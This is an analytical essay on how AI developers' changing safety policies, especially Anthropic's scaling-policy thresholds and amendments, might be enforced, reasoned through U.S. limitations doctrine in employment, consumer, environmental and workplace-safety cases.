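Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February, and not every revision loosened it. Version 3.2, on 29 April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, demand outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewer. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, two weeks before the release of Claude Mythos 5, is harder to classify as looser or stricter. It changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with experts to cause a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the catastrophe need only be comparable to COVID-19.

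The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed most often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the February wording after five weeks, and version 3.4 changed it again in July.

| Version | Effective date | When AI crosses the threshold | What Anthropic promises to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | no separate threshold | nothing specific to AI research |
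| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher (a higher threshold covers dramatic acceleration) | explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | pursue security and monitoring projects, test alignment and report on the results |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress is double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help | as in 3.0 |
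| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | as in 3.1, but progress must also be double the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI | as in 3.0 |

Version 3.1 required only that a continuing trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires that greater acceleration seem likely. Anthropic explained that under the earlier wording, AI might have crossed the threshold while overall progress was steady or slowing, as long as progress would have been much slower without AI. The company wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which would look different from steady or slowing progress.

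The July change came a week before 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on that date, and METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the models had not crossed it. Because the figure was so close to 2, the choice of comparison rate could have determined whether the models were judged to have crossed the threshold.

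In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that if a leading AI company's model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic's next step did not fit that prediction well. On 10 November, it stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

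The declaration may not make outside review compulsory, because review is required only for a report that covers a model over the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, so it could argue that the company has met the threshold but none of its models has. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

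Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November. The pause came nine months after the company withdrew its promise to pause, and did not cover training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Unless Anthropic adds the pause to its policy, the company can end it at any time without breaking a published commitment.

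### Can an amendment be a breach?

A developer that reserves the right to amend its policy has still promised to follow the text in force and to change it only by the stated procedure. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in its log. An amendment of any size breaches the policy if it skips one of these steps and complies if it follows them all.

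Version 3.0 may have fallen slightly short on the last step. In the log, Anthropic describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement for a summary. Anthropic has published marked-up comparisons for smaller revisions, but in May 2026 it listed none for this one, the largest. A court would probably not care much, but the lack of a comparison makes the baseline harder to use.

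An amendment also cannot excuse what a company did before it. Anthropic's evaluations in 2024 were three days late under version 1.0, and they stayed late after version 2.0 doubled the interval. In a more serious example, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic was late to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The gap must have opened by September 2025, while version 2.2 was in force, so its first months should be judged against that version. It is less clear how to judge the later months. Under version 3.0, Anthropic must either keep its safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or report notable deviations. It also promises to maintain its filters, but it could argue from the reporting rule that disclosure was enough.

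Other laws can restrict an amendment even when the policy itself permits it. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, an education company that had promised not to share customers' personal data, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it already held. The agency treated the retroactive change as unfair, and the company settled. By analogy, a developer might be free to weaken its promises to new customers but not to those who had paid for a year's service because of the old promises. The analogy is loose because customers can identify the data a company misused, but few could show what a safety promise was worth to them.

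Anthropic's prospectus is a firmer basis for a claim. Investors can sue over materially false statements in the documents for a public offering, generally within a year of discovering the falsehood and never more than three years after the offering. If Anthropic described its threshold falsely there, the claim would rest on that false statement, which a later amendment to the policy would not cure.

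### Which version to measure against

Between versions 2.1 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research changed from automating a junior researcher to automating the whole research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The promised response changed from showing that risks are acceptable to carrying out a list of projects. Most of Anthropic's changes look modest when each version is compared with the one before, and each has a date and usually a stated reason. From version 3.0 to 3.1 to 3.4, the threshold seems to become clearer.

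But the first version is not always the strictest baseline. Version 1.0 had no separate threshold for AI research, so every later version looks like an improvement on that subject. Anthropic also wrote it when language models were essentially chatbots, and some of its tests were placeholders. An observer who instead used the strictest published wording of each clause as the baseline would hold Anthropic to a policy that never existed as a whole.

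An observer judging whether Anthropic broke its policy can fairly use only the version in force at the time as a baseline. Judging whether the policy has weakened requires an older version, which the observer should name. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses an intermediate baseline, with a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, a period that covers four revisions.

The choice also affects time limits. If a court did treat weakening amendments as breaches that accrue separately, each with a two-year limit, it would be too late by December 2026 to sue over version 2.0, and the limits for versions 2.1 and 2.2 would expire in spring 2027. A claimant could challenge version 3.0 until 24 February 2028, but by then could not recover for the earlier versions. The discovery rule would add little time, because Anthropic published its revisions as it made them.

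### The separate framework for California

Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Anthropic also links that document to similar rules in New York and the European Union. The scaling policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic handles any additional or different legal requirements outside it.

The two documents use different definitions of catastrophic risk. In the scaling policy, it means something like an existential threat or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. California's definition includes a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and it names cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons. The compliance framework therefore has to cover some dangers that the scaling policy leaves out.

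Anthropic put its more ambitious promises in the scaling policy, including the Roadmap, the conditional duties to delay and the promise to try to match competitors' better safeguards. If Anthropic missed a Roadmap goal, California could punish it for failing to follow its compliance framework only if that document repeated the goal. The state's requirement to publish and justify material changes within 30 days also applies only to the compliance framework, so Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary promises without triggering it. The state could still act against materially false statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

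### Would enforcement make companies promise less?

Anthropic's two documents, one for what it must do and one for what it hopes to do, show how a careful company might respond to enforcement. If weakening any promise could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would advise every developer to promise only what it already does. The company with the vaguest framework would then face the least legal risk. Developers would also have less reason to admit mistakes, since a disclosure like Anthropic's 2024 list of shortfalls would have been evidence against it.

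Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment and either fallen behind or used the exception for rivals. Using the exception would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk from its own models. They prefer Anthropic's actual choice to drop the commitment openly and add new reports. A penalty for amendments would push companies towards keeping the promise on paper and using the exception.

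One reply is that Anthropic promised less anyway, although the promise it withdrew was part of a voluntary policy. Anthropic said it withdrew the promise because of competition, unclear tests and slow governments. Letting one company revise its commitments freely can also lead others to weaken theirs, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to do so without adding any new reports.

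Companies also benefit from ambitious promises. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that rivals became more interested in the practice once they heard this. If a developer can withdraw a promise without penalty just before it becomes hard to keep, it gains the recruits and the reputation without doing the hard part of what it promised. Enforcement would probably lead companies to make fewer such promises, but outsiders could rely more on the ones they made. A legislature could also require every framework to cover certain subjects, so that no company could avoid enforcement by promising nothing.

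The objection is convincing against a rule that treats every weakening as a breach. It is much less convincing against a rule that holds a company to the policy currently in force, because the company can still change that policy for the future. Under this milder rule, Anthropic could weaken a commitment just before a deadline, since it may publish an amendment on the day it takes effect. Requiring advance notice of weakening changes would mostly prevent this. With 90 days' notice, the May 2025 change on insiders would have applied from 12 August, and Anthropic would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the stricter standard or wait.

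## Workplace harassment and unequal pay

Anthropic's log dates every amendment, but a developer can let its safety work decline without making any decision that outsiders could date. American courts have often faced gradual wrongs like this in employment cases, where the deadlines are short. An employee who wants to sue under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination at work, must first file a charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The time limit is 180 days after the unlawful practice "occurred", or 300 days if the employee first complains to a state agency with power over such cases. Harassment and underpayment can go on for years, so the courts had to decide when they "occur".

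### Amtrak and Abner Morgan

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). Abner Morgan, a Black man, joined the passenger railway Amtrak in August 1990 as an electrician's helper. He alleged that Amtrak should have hired him as a full electrician, that it kept him out of an apprenticeship programme and disciplined him more harshly than his colleagues because of his race, and that managers used racial slurs. He filed his charge on 27 February 1995, and Amtrak fired him four days later. The 300-day period before his charge began on 3 May 1994, so more than three and a half years of the alleged discrimination fell outside the limit.

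The trial judge excluded the older conduct, reasoning that Morgan had believed at the time that Amtrak was discriminating against him and could have filed sooner. A jury then found for Amtrak on the remaining claims. The appeals court ordered a new trial because it held that an employee could sue over any older act that was sufficiently related to a recent one. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches and treated Morgan's complaints as two different kinds of wrong.

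All nine justices agreed that a discrete act, such as firing someone or refusing a promotion, starts its own filing period on the day it happens. A recent act does not make a claim over an older one timely, however closely the two are related. Morgan could sue over a suspension, a denial of training and an allegedly false accusation that he had threatened a manager, because all three fell within the 300 days. He could use the older discrete acts only as background evidence.

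Five justices applied a different rule to a hostile work environment, which is harassment severe or frequent enough to change the conditions of someone's job. A single slur is usually not enough for a lawsuit, so the violation consists of many acts and "cannot be said to occur on any particular day". If one of those acts falls within the filing period, the employee can claim for the whole series.

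In an example from Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, harassment takes place on days 1 to 100, stops for 300 days and resumes with one more act on day 401. If that act is part of the same hostile environment, an employee who then files a charge can still recover for the first 100 days, even if the employee knew on day 100 that they already had enough for a claim. On this point, *Morgan* is more favorable to plaintiffs than the California version of the doctrine, which did not help the customer who had been recording disputed copies for years.

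### Which acts belong together

Thomas gave no formula for deciding whether acts form one practice. He agreed with the appeals court that the incidents Morgan described could be joined because they were of the same type, happened fairly often and involved the same managers. Egan's *Does the Continuing Violations Doctrine Apply to Title IX* quotes a later version of the test, "similar conduct by the same individuals suggesting a persistent, ongoing pattern". A new act does not bring earlier acts into the claim if it is unrelated to them. The employer can also break the series by intervening, perhaps by disciplining the harassers or moving them elsewhere.

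An employer facing a very old claim can also raise the defence of laches if it shows that the employee was not diligent and that the delay harmed its case, for example because a witness had died. The U.S. Supreme Court majority relied on this defence to answer the complaint that its rule would leave employers helpless. But the Court did not decide whether an employer could use laches against the EEOC, and noted that defendants traditionally cannot use it against the government. A developer sued by a regulator might therefore lack this protection.

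Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by three others, dissented on hostile environment claims. She agreed that a hostile environment was a cumulative wrong, but thought that each day of it was a separate occurrence and that employees should not recover for days before the filing period. Otherwise, she argued, someone who had endured harassment for ten years could wait until the eleventh to complain. Title VII limits back pay to the two years before the charge, but O'Connor noted that an employee could still win damages for pain and suffering from long before that. She added that in antitrust law, a new act in an old conspiracy does not revive claims over the earlier acts.

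O'Connor's rule amounts to separate accrual for each day of harassment. It would do more to reduce what employers pay for old harassment than to spare them from arguing about it, because a court may have to hear about earlier years to decide whether the environment was hostile last month. She did not dispute that employees could use old acts as background.

### Lilly Ledbetter's pay

Five years later, in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co., Inc.* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether unequal pay was more like a series of discrete acts or more like a hostile environment. The plaintiff, Lilly Ledbetter, worked at a tyre plant in Alabama from 1979 to 1998, mostly as an area manager. Her salary was at first in line with those of men doing similar work. By the end of 1997, she was the only woman among 16 area managers and earned $3,727 a month, while the men earned between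 $4,286 and $5,236, or 15% to 40% more.

Goodyear kept salaries confidential. According to *I Dissent* (2020), an article on the bar association blog NWSidebar, Ledbetter was surprised in 1998 to find a piece of paper in her work mailbox showing her yearly salary, $44,724, and a figure of $59,028 for male peers. She contacted the EEOC in March 1998, so the 180-day cutoff was 26 September 1997. A jury found that Goodyear had discriminated against her and awarded her back pay and damages.

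An appeals court overturned the verdict. Goodyear had made only two decisions about Ledbetter's pay since the cutoff, both to deny her a raise, and the court found too little evidence that either was discriminatory. Ledbetter did not challenge that finding, but argued that every recent paycheck was unlawful because earlier discrimination had made it smaller.

The Supreme Court rejected her argument by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that her type of claim required both an employment practice and an intent to discriminate. Supervisors might have had that intent when they evaluated her years earlier, but she did not allege that anyone had it when Goodyear issued the later cheques. He wrote that "current effects alone cannot breathe life into prior, uncharged discrimination". The Court held that she should have filed a charge within 180 days of each discriminatory pay decision.

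Alito also thought that intent was especially hard to judge at a late trial. Records usually show what an employer decided about pay, but evidence of its reasons fades quickly. Ledbetter's case mainly concerned one supervisor, who she said had retaliated after she rejected his sexual advances, and he had died before the trial.

Writing for the majority, Alito distinguished Ledbetter's case from one involving an openly discriminatory pay scale, where each paycheck is a new violation because the employer is still discriminating on purpose. He also accepted that Ledbetter would have avoided the problem under the Equal Pay Act, which does not require proof of intent, but she had dropped that claim before the trial. The decision is therefore of limited help to a developer that repeatedly breaks a promise if the claimant has to prove only the breach and not the reason for it.

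Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters, argued that an employee knows at once if the company fires her, but unequal pay often develops in small increments and the employee seldom sees what others earn. Someone who gets a raise has little reason to suspect that her colleagues got larger ones. Ginsburg cited research that found a third of private employers had rules against discussing wages, while only one in ten had a policy of openness about pay. She thought the majority's rule would force many employees to sue "too soon to prevail" and bar them from suing once the gap was large enough to prove.

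Arithmetic supports Ginsburg's point. If two managers start on the same salary and get annual raises of 5% and 3%, the first earns about 2% more after one year, which is hardly worth a lawsuit. After 19 years, the first earns 44% more.

Ginsburg's two reasons for allowing the claim lead to different remedies. If each paycheck is a new violation, an employee can challenge recent pay but not recover for all the earlier years. If unequal pay resembles a hostile environment, the employee could recover for the entire series of paychecks. Ginsburg drew on both ideas but accepted that Ledbetter, by waiting, had lost the chance to recover for paychecks from 1979 to late 1997. Alito objected that the dissent's rule would let an employee challenge a 20-year-old decision even after knowing everything about it from the start. Ginsburg replied that no sensible judge would allow such a suit, since the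 employer could raise laches as a defense.

The dissent is more persuasive about what employees can find out about pay than about the wording of Title VII. But the fact that pay is often hidden mainly supports a discovery rule. The majority did not decide whether Title VII has such a rule, because Ledbetter did not argue that it would change the result.

### What Congress changed

The U.S. Congress overrode the decision with the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*. Unlawful pay discrimination now occurs when an employer adopts a discriminatory decision, when an employee becomes subject to it, and each time the employer pays wages that result from it, even in part. Each such paycheck starts a new period for filing a charge. Congress backdated the change to 28 May 2007, the day before the Supreme Court's ruling, and extended it to discrimination based on age and disability.

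The law limits back pay more tightly. An employee can recover it for up to two years before the charge, as long as the recent violations are similar or related to the older ones. On a charge from late March 1998, like Ledbetter's, back pay could reach to late March 1996 but would not cover the 17 years before that. At the pay gap of late 1997, two years of back pay would come to about $13,400 if the court compared her with the lowest-paid man and about $36,200 if it compared her with the highest-paid.

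This limit partly addresses a warning from business. When the court ruled in 2007, Robin Conrad of the Chamber of Commerce's litigation arm told The Washington Post (2007) that the opposite result would have exposed employers to "decades-old claims of discrimination". Under the 2009 law, an employer can face a trial about a decision from decades ago, but it does not owe decades of back pay. Alito's concern about evidence remains, because the law does not address cases where witnesses have died.

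Congress in effect separated the deadline for suing from the period for which an employee can recover back pay. A judge who applies the continuing-violation doctrine usually decides both at once, which makes the doctrine much more powerful and controversial.

### Several doctrines with one name

Kyle Graham's *The Continuing Violations Doctrine* (2007) attributes part of the controversy over the doctrine to courts confusing two rules. The first combines many acts into a single claim, and the second, like separate accrual, divides what looks like one old claim into several.

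In *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC* (2013), a federal appeals court identified at least three meanings of "continuing violation". It can mean a series of separate violations, a set of acts that are unlawful only in combination, or a completed violation that still causes harm. Courts generally give no extra time to bring a claim for the third kind, and the *Ledbetter* majority put the smaller paychecks in that category.

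In *Limestone Development Corp. v. Village of Lemont, Illinois* (Posner, 2008), Judge Richard Posner wanted to reserve the continuing violation doctrine for acts that become unlawful by accumulation. He called the doctrine "misnamed" and gave the example of an employer that pays less than the minimum wage for ten years. That violation continues in the ordinary sense, but the worker could have sued over the first short paycheck and cannot wait to sue over all ten years at once. In the case itself, a landowner accused a village and its allies of a long scheme to block a marina and force a cheap sale. The landowner sued in 2005 and relied on two alleged frauds from 2003 to revive claims from the 1990s. Posner refused to revive them because the alleged pattern had been well established years before 2003.

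Courts can struggle to decide which acts belong together even when they know which rule they are applying. Before *Morgan*, one federal appeals court asked whether the acts were related, another asked whether the employee could reasonably have sued earlier, and a third weighed several factors. In *Rethinking the Continuing Violation Doctrine*, Peled (2015) argues that such tests give unpredictable results because courts have no coherent theory of why a continuing wrong deserves more time to sue, and because events are often hard to divide into separate parts. Whether acts seem related can depend on how broadly a judge describes them. A judge might group a late safety report with an unfilled safety job as "neglect of safety", or treat them as a missed deadline and a hiring decision with little in common.

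Critics also worry about old evidence and liability without a clear end. Deschenaux (2020), in *Long-Term Sexual Harassment Claim Not Barred*, describes a Californian who alleged harassment during most of her ten years at a pool and spa builder. The time limit was one year, but an appeals court let her sue because some of the alleged harassment fell within that year and was related to the rest. In criminal law, a similar doctrine postpones the date on which some crimes count as complete. Boles (2012), in *Easing the Tension Between Statutes of Limitations and the Continuing Offense Doctrine*, found that federal courts disagreed about which crimes qualify and warned that defendants could be prosecuted on stale evidence.

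Peled would solve the problem of old claims by changing the remedy. The doctrine would let a court order the defendant to stop, but Peled leaves compensation for the past to other rules, such as those for late discovery. This has some appeal for AI commitments, because a regulator may care more about getting a model tested than about collecting money for old failures. But if an order to comply were the only consequence, a developer could save money by neglecting its promise until someone sued.

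### Why courts keep the doctrine

Graham criticizes the usual justifications for doing little to explain or predict what courts decide. But he finds that courts mostly use the doctrine where it serves fairness or efficiency better than any other rule about time limits would. He recommends that they do so deliberately, and he thinks the result in *Ledbetter* is consistent with that approach.

Gregory Turley, a prisoner in Illinois, complained that officials had locked down his prison 25 times between January 2008 and October 2010, keeping prisoners in their cells without yard time for a total of 534 days. The state argued that part of his claim was too late under a two-year limit. Cudahy (2013), in *Turley v. Rednour*, held that the limit ran from the last lockdown, because it would be unreasonable to make a prisoner sue separately over every incident. Requiring 25 lawsuits would have been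 inefficient, burdening the court and the prison as well as Turley. It might also have hidden the wrong he alleged, since the longest lockdown lasted 81 days and the state argued that no lockdown shorter than 90 days could violate the constitution.

In the dispute over copier bills, the Supreme Court of California accepted the fairness argument that small harms can build up without a clear date. This argument is convincing when nobody could have dated the breach, but weaker when the claimant kept a record of each wrong and waited. *Morgan* allows the late claim in both situations and relies on laches, a defense against unreasonable and prejudicial delay, to deal with the second. Posner's approach would generally require the claimant to sue once the pattern was clear.

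### A missing report and a shrinking safety team

*Morgan* interprets Title VII, so courts hearing cases about AI commitments could use a different rule. EU law has its own rule for repeated infringements. But the distinction between discrete and cumulative wrongs is useful for sorting safety commitments.

A developer that releases a model without the safety report it promised commits a discrete act, like an employer that fires someone. If the developer does it again a year later, the second violation has its own filing deadline and does not extend the deadline for the first.

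The same reasoning applies to the invented developer that promised 12 weeks of testing and fell short six times. Each short test broke the promise by itself, and under *Morgan* a claimant cannot combine such acts just because they are related. A court following *Morgan* would let the regulator sue over only the last two tests, as under separate accrual, and use the other four as background evidence. To sue over all six, the regulator would need a court that applied a looser standard, like the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Morgan*.

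A model usually stays on the market after its release. Under the reasoning of the *Ledbetter* majority, its continued availability could be only an effect of the original breach, which would not restart the limitations period. But if the developer had promised not to *offer* a model without a report, each day on the market could be a new breach. A legislature could remove the doubt, as Congress did for discriminatory pay in 2009, by stating that a violation occurs each day the developer offers the model without the report.

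A promise to maintain adequate safety staffing is closer to the duty to keep a workplace free of harassment. Suppose a developer makes this promise and has 40 people on its safety team on 1 January 2027. One person leaves at the end of each month and the developer replaces nobody, so only ten remain by the end of June 2029. It rebuilds the team in July. A regulator with a two-year limit sues on 1 January 2031, and the court decides that "adequate" meant at least 25 people. The team had fallen to 24 at the end of April 2028, so it was too small for 14 months.

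Under the majority's rule in *Morgan*, the regulator could pursue all 14 months, because the six departures in 2029 fall within the two years and the unfilled jobs are similar, frequent and presumably the responsibility of the same executives. O'Connor's rule would allow a claim only for the six months from January 2029. Posner's rule would probably give the same result if the regulator could have recognised the shortage before 2029. If the developer had rebuilt the team in the autumn of 2028 and then let it shrink again, even the *Morgan* majority might treat the first decline as a separate wrong.

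The analogy with harassment is imperfect because anyone with the staff list can count a safety team. If the developer had promised "at least 25 people", the breach would have begun on a known day and each later day would have been a separate breach, so there would be little reason to treat the whole decline as one wrong. A developer that made a vague promise could therefore face older claims than one that made an exact promise, although the regulator would first have to prove what "adequate" meant.

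The wording of a commitment can also show whether the duty is ongoing. Holland & Hart's *Tenth Circuit Clarifies Application of the Continuing Violation and Repeated Violations Doctrines* discusses a case in which Congress exempted some applications from a moratorium and renewed the exemption every year. The court inferred from the renewals that the government had an ongoing duty to review pending applications. By analogy, a developer that republishes a staffing promise every year would struggle to argue that the promise applied only on the day it was first made.

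It would be harder to combine a late report, a weaker test and a shrinking team into one claim. The incidents Morgan alleged also varied, from racial jokes to remarks about whether Black employees could be supervisors, but they all contributed to a hostile environment, which Title VII treats as a single violation. A developer that had promised to keep its overall safety work at a certain standard might face a similar combined claim. But if it had made only separate promises about reports, tests and staff, a court following *Morgan* would probably apply a separate time limit to each.

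## Copier bills, power-plant permits and injury records

Courts outside employment law also have to decide whether a lapse was one past breach, a series of separate breaches or one continuing breach. They usually look first at what the duty required, so whether a ten-year-old lapse can still be challenged can depend on a few words in a contract or regulation.

### Canon's test copies

Jamshid Aryeh, the customer in the California copier case, ran a copy shop and leased machines from Canon Business Solutions in November 2001 and February 2002. His monthly rent covered a set number of copies, and he paid extra for any more. He soon noticed that Canon's meter readings were higher than the number of copies he made. Canon did not respond to his complaints, so he kept his own records and concluded that its employees were running test copies during service visits and charging him for them. He alleged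 at least 5,028 such copies over 17 visits between February 2002 and November 2004.

Aryeh sued in January 2008. The trial judge counted the four-year time limit from the first overcharge, in February 2002, and dismissed the whole claim as almost two years late. The Supreme Court of California declined to apply the continuing-violation doctrine, partly because Aryeh could have sued over each overcharge separately.

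Part of Aryeh's claim survived because of separate accrual. Canon billed him every month, and the court held that Canon's duty not to include unfair charges arose again with each bill. He could therefore sue over charges from January 2004 onwards, roughly the last third of the period, but not over earlier ones. The court allowed the case to continue without deciding whether the charges were unfair.

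Canon had objected that Aryeh was complaining about a single deception when he signed the leases. The court replied that it might have agreed if he had alleged nothing else. The distinction between a single deception and repeated wrongs could also matter in contracts for AI services. If a developer misleads a customer about its safety testing when they sign a three-year contract, the customer may have only one claim, which dates from the signing. But if the contract obliges the developer to test every new version, each untested version is a new breach with its own time limit for suing.

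Most of the California cases on separate accrual concern regular payments. In 1936, for example, the state's highest court let a widow who had missed a six-month deadline claim current and future pension payments, but not the old ones. Safety duties seldom fall due every month, so a claimant would have to point to some other recurring event, perhaps each model release or each quarterly report.

### Lost trackers and continuing danger

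In *Ireland-Gordy v. Tile, Inc* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of California considered a continuing-violation argument about a technology product. Tile sells small devices that help people find lost belongings. On 10 March 2017, Stephanie Ireland-Gordy found one hidden in her car, and Tile told her it was linked to the email address of a man she knew was stalking her. She and another plaintiff sued Tile and its partner Amazon on 14 August 2023, alleging that Tile had ignored warnings about stalkers and refused to add obvious safeguards. The longest time limit for any of their claims was four years.

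The plaintiffs argued that the wrong was continuing because they still faced a threat. Their stalker had activated two other trackers at the same time as the first, and nobody had found them. Judge Rita Lin accepted that some facts could support an inference of ongoing stalking, but the complaint described none after 2017. Ireland-Gordy reported that someone had broken the lock on her front gate in 2024, but did not connect this with the earlier stalking or with a Tile device. On 6 August 2025, Lin dismissed their claims because they were filed too late.

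The plaintiffs lost because they described a danger that might have continued but no new wrong, so the ruling does not exclude technology products from the continuing-violation doctrine. Someone injured by an AI model in 2027 who sued in 2034 would face the same difficulty if they could show only that the developer still offered the model. A regulator may be in a better position because it can often enforce a duty without showing that anyone was hurt. It would then need to show only that the duty was still in force and that the developer was still breaking it.

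### Power plants without permits

American courts have disagreed about whether such a duty exists when the owner of a power plant never obtained a construction permit. Under the Clean Air Act, an owner must get a permit before building or substantially modifying a large polluting plant in an area with relatively clean air. The permit requires the "best available control technology", which is a limit on emissions based on the greatest reduction the plant can reasonably achieve. Owners may need a separate permit to operate.

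Between 1994 and 1999, Commonwealth Edison modified five coal-fired plants in Illinois without construction permits, maintaining that it did not need them. It then sold the plants to Midwest Generation. The federal government and Illinois sued in 2009, at least ten years after the work, although the general time limit for seeking federal penalties is five years. They argued that every day a plant ran without the permit was a new violation.

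In *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC*, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and its neighbours, disagreed. Judge Frank Easterbrook noted that Congress had headed the section "Preconstruction requirements" and that it prohibited *constructing* a plant without a permit. If the companies needed permits, which the court assumed without deciding, the violation was complete when construction began. Easterbrook found nothing in the text to suggest that running the finished plant was a new violation each day, though he added that Congress does sometimes write laws that way.

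Once the five years had passed, Commonwealth Edison could therefore act as if it had all the construction permits it needed, even if it had skipped some. Other rules still governed the plants' emissions. The government kept its claims under those rules, and the parties settled the remaining claims in a court-approved agreement in May 2018, according to Jones Day (2018), the law firm that defended Midwest Generation. An AI developer that escaped a claim over a missing test might not be subject to any equivalent rules.

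In 2007, the Sixth Circuit, a different federal appeals court, had reached the opposite result in *National Parks Conservation Association, Inc. v. Tennessee Valley Authority*. In 1988, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, had replaced about 58,000 feet of tubing, roughly a quarter of the total, in a boiler at its Bull Run plant. TVA did not get the permit required for a major modification. Environmental groups sued almost 13 years later, on 13 February 2001.

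The judges relied on Tennessee's regulations, which the Clean Air Act makes enforceable in federal court. One required that a major modification "shall apply best available control technology", without limiting that duty to the construction period. Another allowed the state to issue a construction permit after the work was done, and the majority read it as a continuing duty to get one. If the 1988 work was a major modification, TVA therefore committed a new violation each day it ran the plant without the technology or the permit. The groups could seek penalties for violations since 13 February 1996, but not for the eight years before that.

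The majority expressly declined to decide whether the continuing-violation doctrine applies to environmental cases. It found many separate breaches and allowed claims over the recent ones, as the California judges did in Aryeh's case.

Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, compared TVA to a carpenter who fails to repair a roof as promised. The homeowner suffers a new harm every time it rains, but the carpenter has broken the contract only once. The comparison fits a promise to repair the roof. If the carpenter had promised to keep the roof watertight for ten years, each leak could be a new breach. The judges disagreed mainly about which of these promises Tennessee's rules resembled.

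In October 2007, seven months after the Tennessee decision, TVA won *National Parks and Conservation Association Inc. v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2007) in the Eleventh Circuit, a case about work on an Alabama plant in 1982–83. Easterbrook sided with the Eleventh Circuit but thought the Tennessee decision was consistent with his own reading, because that decision depended on state rules. He left the trial judge to decide whether the Illinois plants were also subject to a state rule of that kind.

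TVA also won the Tennessee case in March 2010, when the trial court ruled that the boiler work was routine maintenance and exempt from the permit rules, according to the law firm Barclay Damon's *Federal Court Finds That Projects Were "Routine Maintenance" Under The Clean Air* (2010). It had taken 22 years to decide whether replacing a quarter of the tubing counted as a major modification. A regulator and a developer could have a similar dispute over whether a release is a new model or an update of an old one, and even a well-drafted continuing duty would not settle it.

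### The injuries that Volks did not record

The permit cases concern things a company did without permission, but safety rules for AI more often require paperwork. The leading American case on missing paperwork is the D.C. Circuit's *AKM LLC v. Secretary of Labor* (2012), known as "Volks" because AKM traded as Volks Constructors. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to record serious injuries within seven days and keep the records for five years after the end of the year they cover. OSHA must cite an employer within six months of the "occurrence" of a violation.

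OSHA began inspecting Volks on 10 May 2006 and found that the company had neglected its records since January 2002. On 8 November, it issued citations and fines totaling $13,300 for 102 injuries missing from the company's log, 67 incomplete incident reports and two failures in the yearly reviews. The last of the injuries occurred on 22 April, and Volks had until 29 April to record it, so OSHA missed the six-month limit for citing even that violation by ten days. If OSHA had issued the citations on the day the inspection began, it could have cited violations going back to November 2005.

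OSHA argued that Volks had been breaking the rules every day, because the duty to record an injury lasted as long as the duty to save the record. All three judges rejected this argument and threw out the citations, but for different reasons.

Judge Janice Rogers Brown, writing for two of the judges, held that the statute did not allow OSHA to treat the missing records as a continuing violation. The duties to make a record and to save it were separate, and "one cannot keep what never existed". If OSHA were right, it could require employers to save records for 30 years and then cite an employer for failing to make one 30 years earlier. "There is truly no end to such madness," Brown wrote. She thought Congress had set a short time limit so that OSHA would act while it could still make the workplace safer.

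The majority's reading oddly gives more protection to an employer that never records an injury than to one that records it and then loses the form. Suppose a worker was injured on 1 May 2002. If the employer never recorded the injury, OSHA had until early November 2002 to issue a citation. If the employer recorded it and then lost the form, OSHA had until the middle of 2008.

Judge Merrick Garland agreed that OSHA was too late, but only because of how it had written its regulations. They set a seven-day deadline and generally did not require employers to correct old records. Where a rule does impose a continuing duty to act, Garland wrote, a company violates it until it complies, and the time limit does not start to run until then. For example, an employer that must keep a guard on a machine breaks the rule every day the guard is missing. The majority also accepted that unsafe machines and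 untrained workers might be continuing violations.

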